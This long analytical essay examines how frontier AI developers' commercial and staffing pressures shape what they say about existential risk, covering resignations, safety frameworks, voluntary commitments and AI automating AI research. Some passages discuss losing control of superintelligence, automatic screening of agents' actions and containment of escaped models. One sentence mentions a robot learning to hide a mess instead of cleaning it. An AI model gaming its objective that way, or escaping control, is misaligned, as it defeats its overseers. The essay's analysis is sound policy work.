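As Anthropic grew, mission-minded staff made up a smaller share of the company. If its technical staff grew by 152% a year and nobody left, the original members would make up 40% of the total after one year and 16% after two. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people who know the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Five anonymous sources are too few to show what employees in general think, and former employees may be more critical than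 those who stayed. But their account is what one would expect of a company that has hired so quickly. A company also has less reason to worry about disappointing mission-minded staff when they make up less of its workforce.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team that aimed to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over the four years. The announcement also advertised jobs on the team and encouraged machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to apply.

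The promise was smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team would get 20 units over four years. If it secured another 900 units in that time, the team's share would be 2% of the total.

OpenAI apparently did not deliver even the computing power it had promised the team. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote on X that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Goldman 2026). Fortune reported at the time, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never provided the promised share. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

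Outsiders could not check the 20% promise, because OpenAI published no accounts of how it divided its computing power. Staff could, and ten months later some of them said publicly that the company had not kept it. Outsiders might otherwise never have found out. By then, however, OpenAI had already benefited from the promise in recruiting, and Leike had been unable to make the company keep it while he worked there.

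### Paying for silence

The week Leike resigned, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he left in April, and believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the threat to do so, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and allowed OpenAI to take back vested shares, though he may have signed them without reading them closely. Within days OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from their non-disparagement promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. In June thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI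 and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff publicly raise concerns about risk. Anthropic acknowledged in July that some of its severance agreements had also included non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

Secret agreements of this kind make departures less reliable evidence for outsiders. Suppose 20 people who think a company is reckless leave it in a year, and half of them would normally say so publicly. If an agreement silences nine of those ten, the public hears one warning, about as many as it would hear from a company with two worried leavers and no agreement. Outsiders can allow for this if they know about the agreement, but otherwise they will assume that the people who stayed silent had no concerns.

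### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, the 27-year-old whose resignation began the public argument of September 2026, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that he had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. On 8 September he said in seven posts on X that neither company was acting responsibly and called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

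He did not accuse Anthropic of any particular misconduct, though many outlets called him a whistleblower. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. But he worried about what would come next, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought colleagues were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify carrying on. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so his account is better evidence of what its researchers believe than of how the company behaves under pressure.

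Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares but still owned shares in OpenAI. His criticism went against that remaining interest, because he accused both companies, and anything that frightened investors or brought stricter laws would have hurt OpenAI too. His accusations therefore don't fit the suspicion that he was trying to help OpenAI by damaging its rival.

Other Anthropic employees had left with warnings before. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research, resigned in February 2026. In his resignation letter, he wrote of "a whole series of interconnected crises" and not only of AI, according to NE Herald's *'World in peril’: Anthropic Safeguards head Mrinank Sharma quits* (2026). The letter was open to many interpretations. Coxon's message was much plainer and reached far more people. By 13 September his posts had 169 million views, which *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software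 developer's blog, puts at 28 times the figure for Leike's resignation.

The public replies from Coxon's colleagues were more unusual than his resignation. Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right and that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found these replies more shocking than the original posts. He also remembered hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that OpenAI was months away from runaway self-improvement. That engineer was wrong, so a forecast is not reliable just because it comes from a sincere insider.

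According to paddo, Amodei then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." An employer would normally be angry with a senior employee who wrote what Hubinger did weeks before a share sale. Amodei may simply have agreed, but he also had little choice, because disciplining Hubinger might have led other safety researchers to resign, and potential recruits would have noticed.

Some people suspected the whole episode was a publicity stunt for the share sale. State of AI argued that banks preparing such a sale try hard to prevent such headlines. A more likely explanation, according to the report, is that when a company deliberately recruits people who fear extinction, some of them will occasionally act on that fear. This explanation is better because it requires no secret plan and also accounts for Sharma, Leike and Kokotajlo.

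### Why worried people stay

Far more researchers share Coxon's fears than resign over them, and money is one reason. Coxon says new employees at Anthropic own no shares until they have been there for six months, so someone who becomes alarmed in the fifth month has a strong reason to wait. Even after that, an employee who earns $4 million of shares in equal parts over four years gives up $3 million by leaving after the first year, or $6 million if the price has doubled. Owning shares may also lead her to think the company is less dangerous than she once feared, without her noticing the influence.

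Confidentiality restrains even people who are willing to criticise. Before Coxon's resignation, Hubinger asked the public in *evhub's Shortform* what Anthropic should do differently. He explained that one of his team's main duties was to find the company's safety mistakes. He promised to read every answer but said he would probably not reply, to avoid revealing anything private. Readers learned that Anthropic employed people to look for its mistakes, but not what they had found.

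Loyalty is harder to measure. Researchers work long hours with people they like and admire, and public criticism can feel like betraying friends who share their fears. At a company whose early staff came from one small movement, some of those friendships are older than the company.

The most respectable reason to stay at an AI developer is the hope of doing some good. An Anthropic safety researcher, in a post that The Code archived, wrote that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down" and that existing methods cannot robustly align AI. The researcher had signed an open letter calling for a slower pace, but stayed at Anthropic hoping to make extinction less likely. Someone who resigns loses access to the models and any say in how the company trains them, and their replacement may care less about safety.

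That argument is sound for one person but much weaker for a hundred. A company can replace one alignment researcher within weeks, but if a hundred leave together, it may have to delay a model. Each can reason correctly that resigning alone would achieve nothing, so they all stay. The open letter was one way around this problem, since staff could speak together without first giving up their jobs.

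### What Anthropic told investors about its staff

In its S-1, Anthropic treats staff opinion as something investors should know about. In the sentence on extinction, it acknowledges worry inside the company, which Hubinger's post had made difficult to leave out. Three weeks before the expected filing date, State of AI pointed out that a serving head of alignment science would be on record contradicting any prospectus that played down the danger. The site also predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe only through its effects on the business, such as lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Anthropic did much of that, but it also mentioned the risk to humanity. Its lawyers might have insisted on the sentence anyway, so we can conclude only that Hubinger's post made it riskier to omit.

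The filing also shows how political speech can affect hiring. Anthropic recruits around the world, so the visa decisions it feared from hostile officials would be a serious problem. Nolan reports that the filing also lists Amodei's reputation as a risk. A chief executive who speaks bluntly about danger may therefore attract some researchers but make others harder to employ.

Employees other than the founders receive a special class of shares that, according to Anthropic, carries votes on a few matters but no right to money. Mowshowitz titled one part of his commentary on the filing "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", echoing what OpenAI's employees posted in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman.

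### Honest speech or faster AI?

This record can be read as evidence that staff keep companies honest. Employees revealed that OpenAI had denied its superalignment team resources and had threatened to take away people's shares, and OpenAI dropped the threat within days of the report. In September 2026, Anthropic researchers said publicly that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, a plainer statement than any investor or regulator had obtained.

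But researchers can use their power for other ends. The OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in November 2023 unless Altman returned had many reasons, including loyalty, but his dismissal had also put at risk a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Their threat is the clearest case of staff forcing a frontier developer to change course, and it defeated a board whose job was to put the mission before profit.

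A less flattering reading is that the safety mission draws worried people into building the technology they fear. Coxon, for example, chose Anthropic for its reputation and then worked on making its models more capable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

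How much the mission speeds up AI depends on what the people it attracts would otherwise have done. Suppose Anthropic hires 100 people to make its models more capable. If 70 of them would have done the same work for OpenAI or Google, only the other 30 add to the total effort. Anthropic also hires people to work on alignment, and they may make AI safer. But its founders created another strong competitor by gathering talented people in a new company, and Coxon complained that competition pushes everyone to hurry. Anthropic began with seven people worried about safety, and by September 2026 it was winning the race. AI would very likely have advanced more slowly without it.

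Both readings are probably right. The researchers who publicly say the danger is real also help build the models, or lend their reputation to a company that does. The public has learned a great deal from them about what insiders believe, but there is little sign that their candour has slowed any developer. In the month he agreed with Coxon, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, but the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was admitting outside evaluators.

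Researchers' leverage over developers may not last. It depends on their being hard to replace, and Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly do its research, including its safety research. If a company employs 1,000 researchers but comes to need only 200 to train its next model, it no longer has to worry about 100 resignations.

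## Why do companies under similar pressures say different things?

Frontier developers compete for the same researchers and mostly face the same laws, but those pressures don't decide what they say about danger. Even companies with similar businesses can disagree. Google and Meta both earn most of their money from advertising, so neither has to impress outside investors to pay for its research. Hassabis signed the statement on extinction in May 2023 while running Google DeepMind. About two weeks later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC that such fears were "preposterously ridiculous".

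The table compares five frontier developers based in the West with a chip maker, an investor and a Chinese developer.

| Company | Main income | Regulation that could hurt it most | Can outsiders download its models? | Position on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Business customers | Rules on frontier models; exclusion from government contracts | No | Serious enough that the whole industry should slow down |
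| OpenAI | ChatGPT subscribers and business customers | Rules on frontier models | Some, but not its best | Rapid self-improvement should depend on keeping human control |
| Google DeepMind | Google's advertising and cloud computing | Rules on frontier models; competition law | Smaller ones | Wary of losing control, but determined to lead |
| Meta | Advertising | European rules on AI and data | Many, though Zuckerberg has grown more cautious | Superintelligence raises "novel safety concerns" |
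| xAI | Subscriptions, and advertising on X | Rules on frontier models and on content | Older ones | Musk has put the chance of "annihilation" at 20% |
| Nvidia | Chips | Export controls; anything that slows the building of data centres | Yes | Talk of the end of the world does harm |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Fees and a share of the profits on its investments | Rules that burden startups | Makes none, but wants others to allow it | The fear that AI will decide to kill everyone is a "category error" |
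| DeepSeek | Paid access, and early money from a hedge fund | Chinese approval of public AI services; US controls on chips | Yes, including its best | Says little; one senior researcher fears mass unemployment |

Eight companies are too few to show which of these differences matters. Even four yes-or-no traits would give 16 possible combinations, and at least half would have no example. It is more useful to compare companies that are alike in most respects, or to watch one company change.

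OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products and both need outside money, and in 2026 they sounded rather alike on recursive self-improvement (RSI). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic wrote that whether anyone could solve alignment at that stage was "something we are least certain about". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, but adds that the benefits "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue".

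They differed more over what to do about it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause that several developers in several countries would join and could verify. Its co-founder Clark complained in his newsletter that society could not stop the creation of a superintelligence even if it wanted to.

### What open release does to a company's message

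The clearest difference in the table is between companies that release their models openly and those that don't. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can block a dangerous user, repair a fault or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A company that says its next model might help someone build a biological weapon will struggle to justify letting anyone download it. A closed developer can cite the same danger as a reason to keep control of the model.

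For years, Meta was the best-known Western company to give away powerful models. Zuckerberg explained in a 2024 letter that Meta lost little by releasing them because selling access to models was not its business. In July 2025, while hiring for a new superintelligence laboratory, he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He may have become more worried, but Meta was also spending far more on its models by then, so giving them away cost it more.

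The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI offered all these developers the same terms that summer. It had chapters on transparency, copyright and safety, and the safety chapter dealt with catastrophic risks from the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, while Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts harmful to innovation. Its choice fits Musk's long-standing fear of AI, and it also let xAI avoid the code's commitments on copyright.

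xAI's own safety documents are much calmer than Musk. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) describes the model's expert-level biology as its "area of highest concern" and says that its abilities there significantly exceed those of human experts. But xAI cited existing controls on the spread of weapons and rated its models as "generally posing a low risk of enabling malicious use". That sentence comes straight after an admission that xAI had not tested nuclear or radiological abilities, so the company may have had mainly those in mind.

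Between May and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each put stricter biological safeguards on a new model because they could not rule out that it would help a novice do serious harm. Both companies were subject to the same weapons treaties as xAI but found them less reassuring. Musk's guess of a 20% chance that AI ends in annihilation is about future superhuman AI, while xAI's model card covers a product on sale, so the two do not contradict each other. Still, a customer who read the card would get no hint of Musk's view.

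### Who gains from calm?

Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use to train AI, so it benefits when people are calm about the technology. This incentive is much simpler than any incentive to promote fear, which is what critics of AI companies usually ask about.

Suppose four developers each plan to spend $100 billion on chips next year, largely because the others will. If all four agree to spend $70 billion instead, each saves $30 billion without falling behind the others, and chip makers lose $120 billion in sales. Developers can therefore call a joint slowdown good for humanity and tell their shareholders that it is affordable, while Nvidia would lose sales whether or not the danger from AI is real.

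In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. When Anthropic argued for tighter controls that spring, it mentioned smugglers who hid chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, and Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". Customs officers had caught smugglers doing both, though the quantities were small and the baby bump held ordinary processors. Both companies had a commercial interest in the dispute, since the controls reduce Nvidia's sales and slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

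Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, complained on the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026 about the damage done by "very well-respected people who have painted a doomer narrative". He said it scared people away from investing in AI that would be safer and more useful. If he is right, warnings of extinction put investors off, whereas many critics believe they attract them. Huang is well placed to judge, because the money that investors put into AI companies largely goes on Nvidia's chips. But he would also have a reason to say this if the warnings only made regulation more likely. Nvidia has since bought shares in Anthropic, the company whose message Huang dislikes most.

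Venture capital firms like Andreessen Horowitz buy stakes in young companies. If a firm invests $100 million in a startup that has a 10% chance of returning $3 billion and otherwise fails, the stake is worth $300 million on average. A new safety law that halves the chance of success would cut that average to $150 million. If the startup's product instead causes a disaster, the firm, like any shareholder, loses at most its $100 million. An investor in that position gains by discounting disasters, and can do so without lying.

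Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay closely fits his investment firm's interests. He argued that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals of its own and is no more likely than a toaster to come alive. This is a real argument, but it addresses the weaker version of the opposing case, since a system that pursued the wrong goal could be dangerous without being alive. Andreessen also wanted open-source AI to spread freely. Many startups build on free models, so a rule that made Meta more careful about releasing its models would hurt the firm's investments even if it exempted every startup.

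Marc Andreessen's firm does not always invest in line with his opinions. In September 2024 it helped to fund Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, whose name implies that superintelligence could be unsafe. Perhaps the partners disagreed, or perhaps they thought Sutskever would make money whether or not superintelligence is dangerous. But Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have also spent money in support of their public position, by paying for the largest campaign against AI regulation.

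DeepSeek has had less reason than most developers to talk about AI's risks. A hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for its early work, so it had no outside investors to excite when it released its R1 model in January 2025. A public warning would also have been risky. American officials were already looking for reasons to ban its products and restrict its chips, and China's government, which must approve AI services before the public can use them, was promoting the technology. Liang rarely speaks in public. One of his senior researchers, Chen Deli, said at a conference in November 2025 that he was positive about the technology but feared its effect on society, because AI might do most human work within 20 years.

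People who profit from playing down AI's dangers may still believe what they say. LeCun dismissed fears of extinction while he worked at Meta and still does now that he has left to run his own company. His new company also gives him a stake in AI, so this is weaker evidence of sincerity than it might have been, but he was never simply repeating Meta's line. These companies also don't closely resemble the cigarette makers, who cast doubt on harms they had privately acknowledged, because nobody has produced internal documents in which Huang or Andreessen admits to the danger.

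### How much of its own research does AI do?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published figures within about a month of each other on how much AI was contributing to their own research. They also hire from the same talent pool and train the same kind of model, so this is about as close a comparison as the industry offers.

Anthropic reported on 17 September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from 1% in March, on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. AI worked with people on more than 90% of the research and was fully autonomous in none of it, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. About 30,000 AI agents were running on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Automatic screening blocked about one in 47,000 of their actions, or more than 21,000 that month. Anthropic also disclosed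 that only 6% of its research computing power went to safety in a sample week in July, though it counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work.

Google sounded much less dramatic in October. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on a new model, has a section headed "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and another heading states that AI was automating some parts of the research but that "humans remain involved". But the share of code changes made largely by AI had risen from about 44% in April to 91% in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), though about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

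The two companies' figures do not contradict each other. A code change is much smaller than a research project, and an AI that leads a project may still need help with it, so the figures don't show which company is more automated.

Heavy automation can also speed up research only a little overall. Suppose coding takes up 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 64% as long as before, so it goes about 1.6 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the other 60% would remain. In 2025 DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of Gemini's software by 23%, which cut total training time by about 1%. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran into the same limit when Claude began to write code faster than people could review it.

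Anthropic had played down the effect on overall progress, estimating that AI would have to raise its staff's productivity about ten times more than it had observed before overall progress doubled. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a critique from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disputes this. Its author guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, so a genuine fourfold gain would already be alarming. If that guess is right, Anthropic either exaggerated the productivity gain or understated its effect on overall progress.

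The companies differed most in what they used the figures for. Anthropic was calling for the industry to slow down and preparing to sell shares. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* argued that the public needed such information as the world considered slowing AI, and said the company would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated. A rapid rise from 1% to 26% supported that argument and would also have impressed investors. Google put its finding in the loss-of-control section of its report, where a large acceleration would have counted as a danger and might have led to demands for stronger safeguards. Each company emphasised the part of the mixed evidence that suited its position, although Anthropic had nothing to gain from the 6%.

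### DeepMind in October and November

In an interview the *Financial Times* published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed much of the laboratory's recent progress, and its faster releases, to AI helping to build its successors. Seven weeks earlier, Google had found no significant acceleration. It launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

Kavukcuoglu's interview was for a different audience. His account of a good deal of acceleration helped with shareholders, whereas the safety report's finding of none helped with regulators. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alphabet planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and that worries about this spending wiped about half a trillion dollars off its market value in one day in October. Kavukcuoglu also had personal reasons to show speed.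 He had replaced Hassabis in August, in a restructuring that followed delayed models and the departure of several prominent staff (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the change would speed up the company's work on AI (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*).

Three things weaken that reading. Faisal points out that the interview never quotes Kavukcuoglu saying "recursive self-improvement", which was the newspaper's summary, and that it gives no figure for how much AI helped. The laboratory's work could also have changed in seven weeks, given how quickly AI's share of the code had been rising.

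Both statements could be true. Suppose DeepMind's models gain 10 points on some test every three months. In spring, people produce all 10 points. By autumn, the older methods yield only 6, and AI supplies the other 4. AI is now a major factor in progress, but progress has not accelerated. Releasing four variants in five weeks does not show faster progress either, since a company can release models more often by making smaller changes between them.

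In the interview, Kavukcuoglu said Google would never completely give up human oversight and was wary of losing control of a rogue superintelligence. He also called being at the frontier "priority zero" and said, "I'm 100 per cent certain that we'll be defining the frontier." The difference from October is mostly in emphasis, so it is modest evidence that the audience shaped the message and very little evidence that anyone misled regulators.

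A common measure would make such comparisons much easier. If Google scored its research on the scale Anthropic used, outsiders could see how the two companies differed and whether Google's score changed between a safety report and an interview. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". While that remains true, each company can choose which measure to use as well as what to say.

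### Beliefs that came before the companies

Perhaps these companies say different things mainly because different people founded them. Several founders feared AI before they had AI companies to promote. Shane Legg warned in his 2008 doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power". He co-founded DeepMind two years later, and in 2011, when few people had heard of the company, he called AI his number one risk for the century. He was still working on the subject in June 2026, when he helped lead a 57-page DeepMind report on how AI might go from human level to superintelligence, according to the Chinese-language article *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (新智元, 2026).

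Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in October 2014, more than a year before he helped found OpenAI and almost nine years before xAI. Altman also warned about superhuman machines in a post months before OpenAI existed, and in a second post he said governments should regulate their development. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from building AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which became public years later in a lawsuit, matches what Altman was saying publicly at the time. This is good evidence that he was not inventing a danger to sell a product. The email also contains the argument that frontier developers still use to justify racing.

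Amodei debated the danger in 2013 and co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" while at Google in 2016. The paper dealt with practical failures, such as a cleaning robot that learns to hide a mess instead of cleaning it up, and largely left extinction aside. In 2017, well before Meta released a large language model, Zuckerberg called doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible".

These early views explain the difference between Google and Meta better than advertising revenue does. They don't explain the differences among Altman, Amodei and Musk, who shared much the same fear before they became rivals. Altman supported regulation in 2015, asked for licensing in 2023, called government approval disastrous in 2025 and welcomed a slowdown in 2026. Musk launched xAI within months of signing the pause letter, though in 2024 he supported California's SB 1047, which would have covered his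 own company. Amodei has asked for more regulation as his company has moved ahead. A founder's early beliefs seem to determine whether he talks about extinction at all, while business and politics have more influence on what he asks governments to do about it.

Most of these changes suited the speaker at the time, but AI was also improving quickly, so new evidence could explain many of them. Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind is easier to interpret. Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, had worked for Google since 2013 and long thought that AI more intelligent than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. In 2023 he decided it might come much sooner, and he resigned. He said Google had acted very responsibly, and that he had left so he could talk about the dangers without considering how this affected the company.

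## Do developers act on what they say?

Hinton gave up a senior job so that he could speak freely. A company can make a similar sacrifice by keeping a promise that has become expensive, or by holding back a product that customers would buy. These actions are better evidence of what a company believes than an essay is, provided outsiders can see what the company did and estimate what it gave up.

### Promises to the White House

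In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased models from theft and reporting publicly on what the models can and cannot do. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed a year later. The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

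In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text the companies had signed. The promise to research risks to society, for instance, became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. The researchers then searched the documents each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point for an indicator only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

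OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. The next five after OpenAI were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. All six scored at least 60% and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Two of the 30 indicators concern a forum for sharing information on risks, so members probably had a small advantage.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged a little over 50%. Some of the zeros are less alarming than they look, because several of the companies mostly build products on other developers' models and have few weights of their own to guard. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking the same things of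 very different businesses.

A more serious problem is that the study measured what companies published, which may differ from what they did. A company that does 27 of the 30 things but documents only 15 would score 50%, while one that does 18 and documents them all would score 60%. Companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a careful company might have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights.

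The method can also overrate a company. The researchers excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly to be fair, since a company then controls its own score. OpenAI therefore came first in a study covering 2024, the year its superalignment leaders resigned. Leike said that year that safety had taken a back seat, but nothing he wrote could have lowered OpenAI's score.

The scores also can't show that the commitments changed anything. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models for dangerous abilities before July 2023 and would surely have continued. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making such a commitment, what they did because of it. Without these reports, a company can get credit from a government for what it was already doing.

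### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

Frontier safety frameworks should be easier to judge, because each developer writes its own and can be as exact as it likes. In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria were drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have decades of practice in managing disasters.

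Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the framework from Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
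| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The low scores in the last row are the hardest to excuse, because any company can appoint a senior executive to take charge of risk, or have internal auditors check its safety work, as banks do. Only Anthropic described such an executive in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Low scores for analysing risk may only reflect an immature science, since nobody yet knows how to measure the chance that a model escapes control.

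The frameworks were also weak on the dangers that developers talk about most. To meet the criteria, developers had to explain how they would contain a model that escaped human control, but they mostly offered directions for research. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, because words like "severe" and "acceptable" have no fixed meaning. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development.

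Vague wording like this now has a legal advantage. Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. A developer that promises to stop training when a model passes a certain test risks a fine if it continues, but it could hardly be fined for continuing if it had said only that it may consider stopping. By making promises more binding, the law also gives developers a motive to promise less.

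The absolute scores deserve some scepticism. Three of the researchers helped design the ideal framework behind the criteria, and a standard taken from nuclear power will make almost any young industry look bad. Stelling and colleagues also caution that scoring involves judgement, and that they scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do. The strictness of the criteria matters less for the comparisons between companies, and for the finding that some companies weakened their commitments when they revised them, without explaining why.

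Several developers also judge their own risk relative to their competitors'. Under its April 2025 framework, for example, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If several companies make their commitments conditional in this way, a lapse by one can free the others from theirs.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a firm promise and later became a conditional one. The first version, published in September 2023, sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", a structure based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required stricter security and testing than the one below. Anthropic promised that if its models were about to reach a level for which it lacked adequate safeguards, it would stop training more powerful ones, or delay releasing them, until the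 safeguards were ready. It would do this whatever its rivals did, except in an extreme emergency.

Version 2.0, of October 2024, gave Anthropic more freedom to respond to rivals. If another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would then add little to the total risk. Less noticeably, the company also dropped its original promise to write detailed tests that would warn of the fourth safety level before it trained models at the third. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the later policy described the fourth level only in general terms.

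The newsletter Obsolete asked Anthropic what a commitment was worth if the company could withdraw it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic could not change the policy at will. The chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer" must propose any change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This prevents hasty changes, but everyone involved belongs to Anthropic or its trust, and none of them is accountable to the people the policy is supposed to protect.

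Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This version, which took effect on 14 May 2025, also narrowed the third-level security standard so that Anthropic no longer had to protect its model weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with third-level safeguards. Anthropic put those safeguards in place before the release, so the policy evidently affected its conduct, but the company had eased one requirement just before having to meet it.

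In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans. It replaces fixed conditions for stopping with a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals and regular "Risk Reports", with outside review in some cases. An appendix deals with commitments that depend on competitors. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

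Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. He added that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic gave other reasons when it announced the change: tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and the strictest security measures were probably beyond any single company. A board member wrote that the company should not tie itself "to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

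Kaplan's argument is partly right. Suppose Anthropic's models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rivals' models together have a 9% chance. If Anthropic alone stopped, it would remove about a tenth of the risk, or less if its customers and researchers moved to less cautious companies. But cutting a catastrophic risk by a tenth would help a great deal, so the claim that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" holds only if rivals would add back almost all of that risk, or if Anthropic makes them much safer by continuing to compete.

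Kaplan's argument was also available in 2023. It was already well known that several companies were racing, and a promise to stop regardless of rivals only matters when rivals are close. A company that had never made the promise could reasonably use this argument to explain why not, but Anthropic had made it. For 29 months the promise helped Anthropic with recruits and officials, and eleven other companies followed its example with frameworks of their own.

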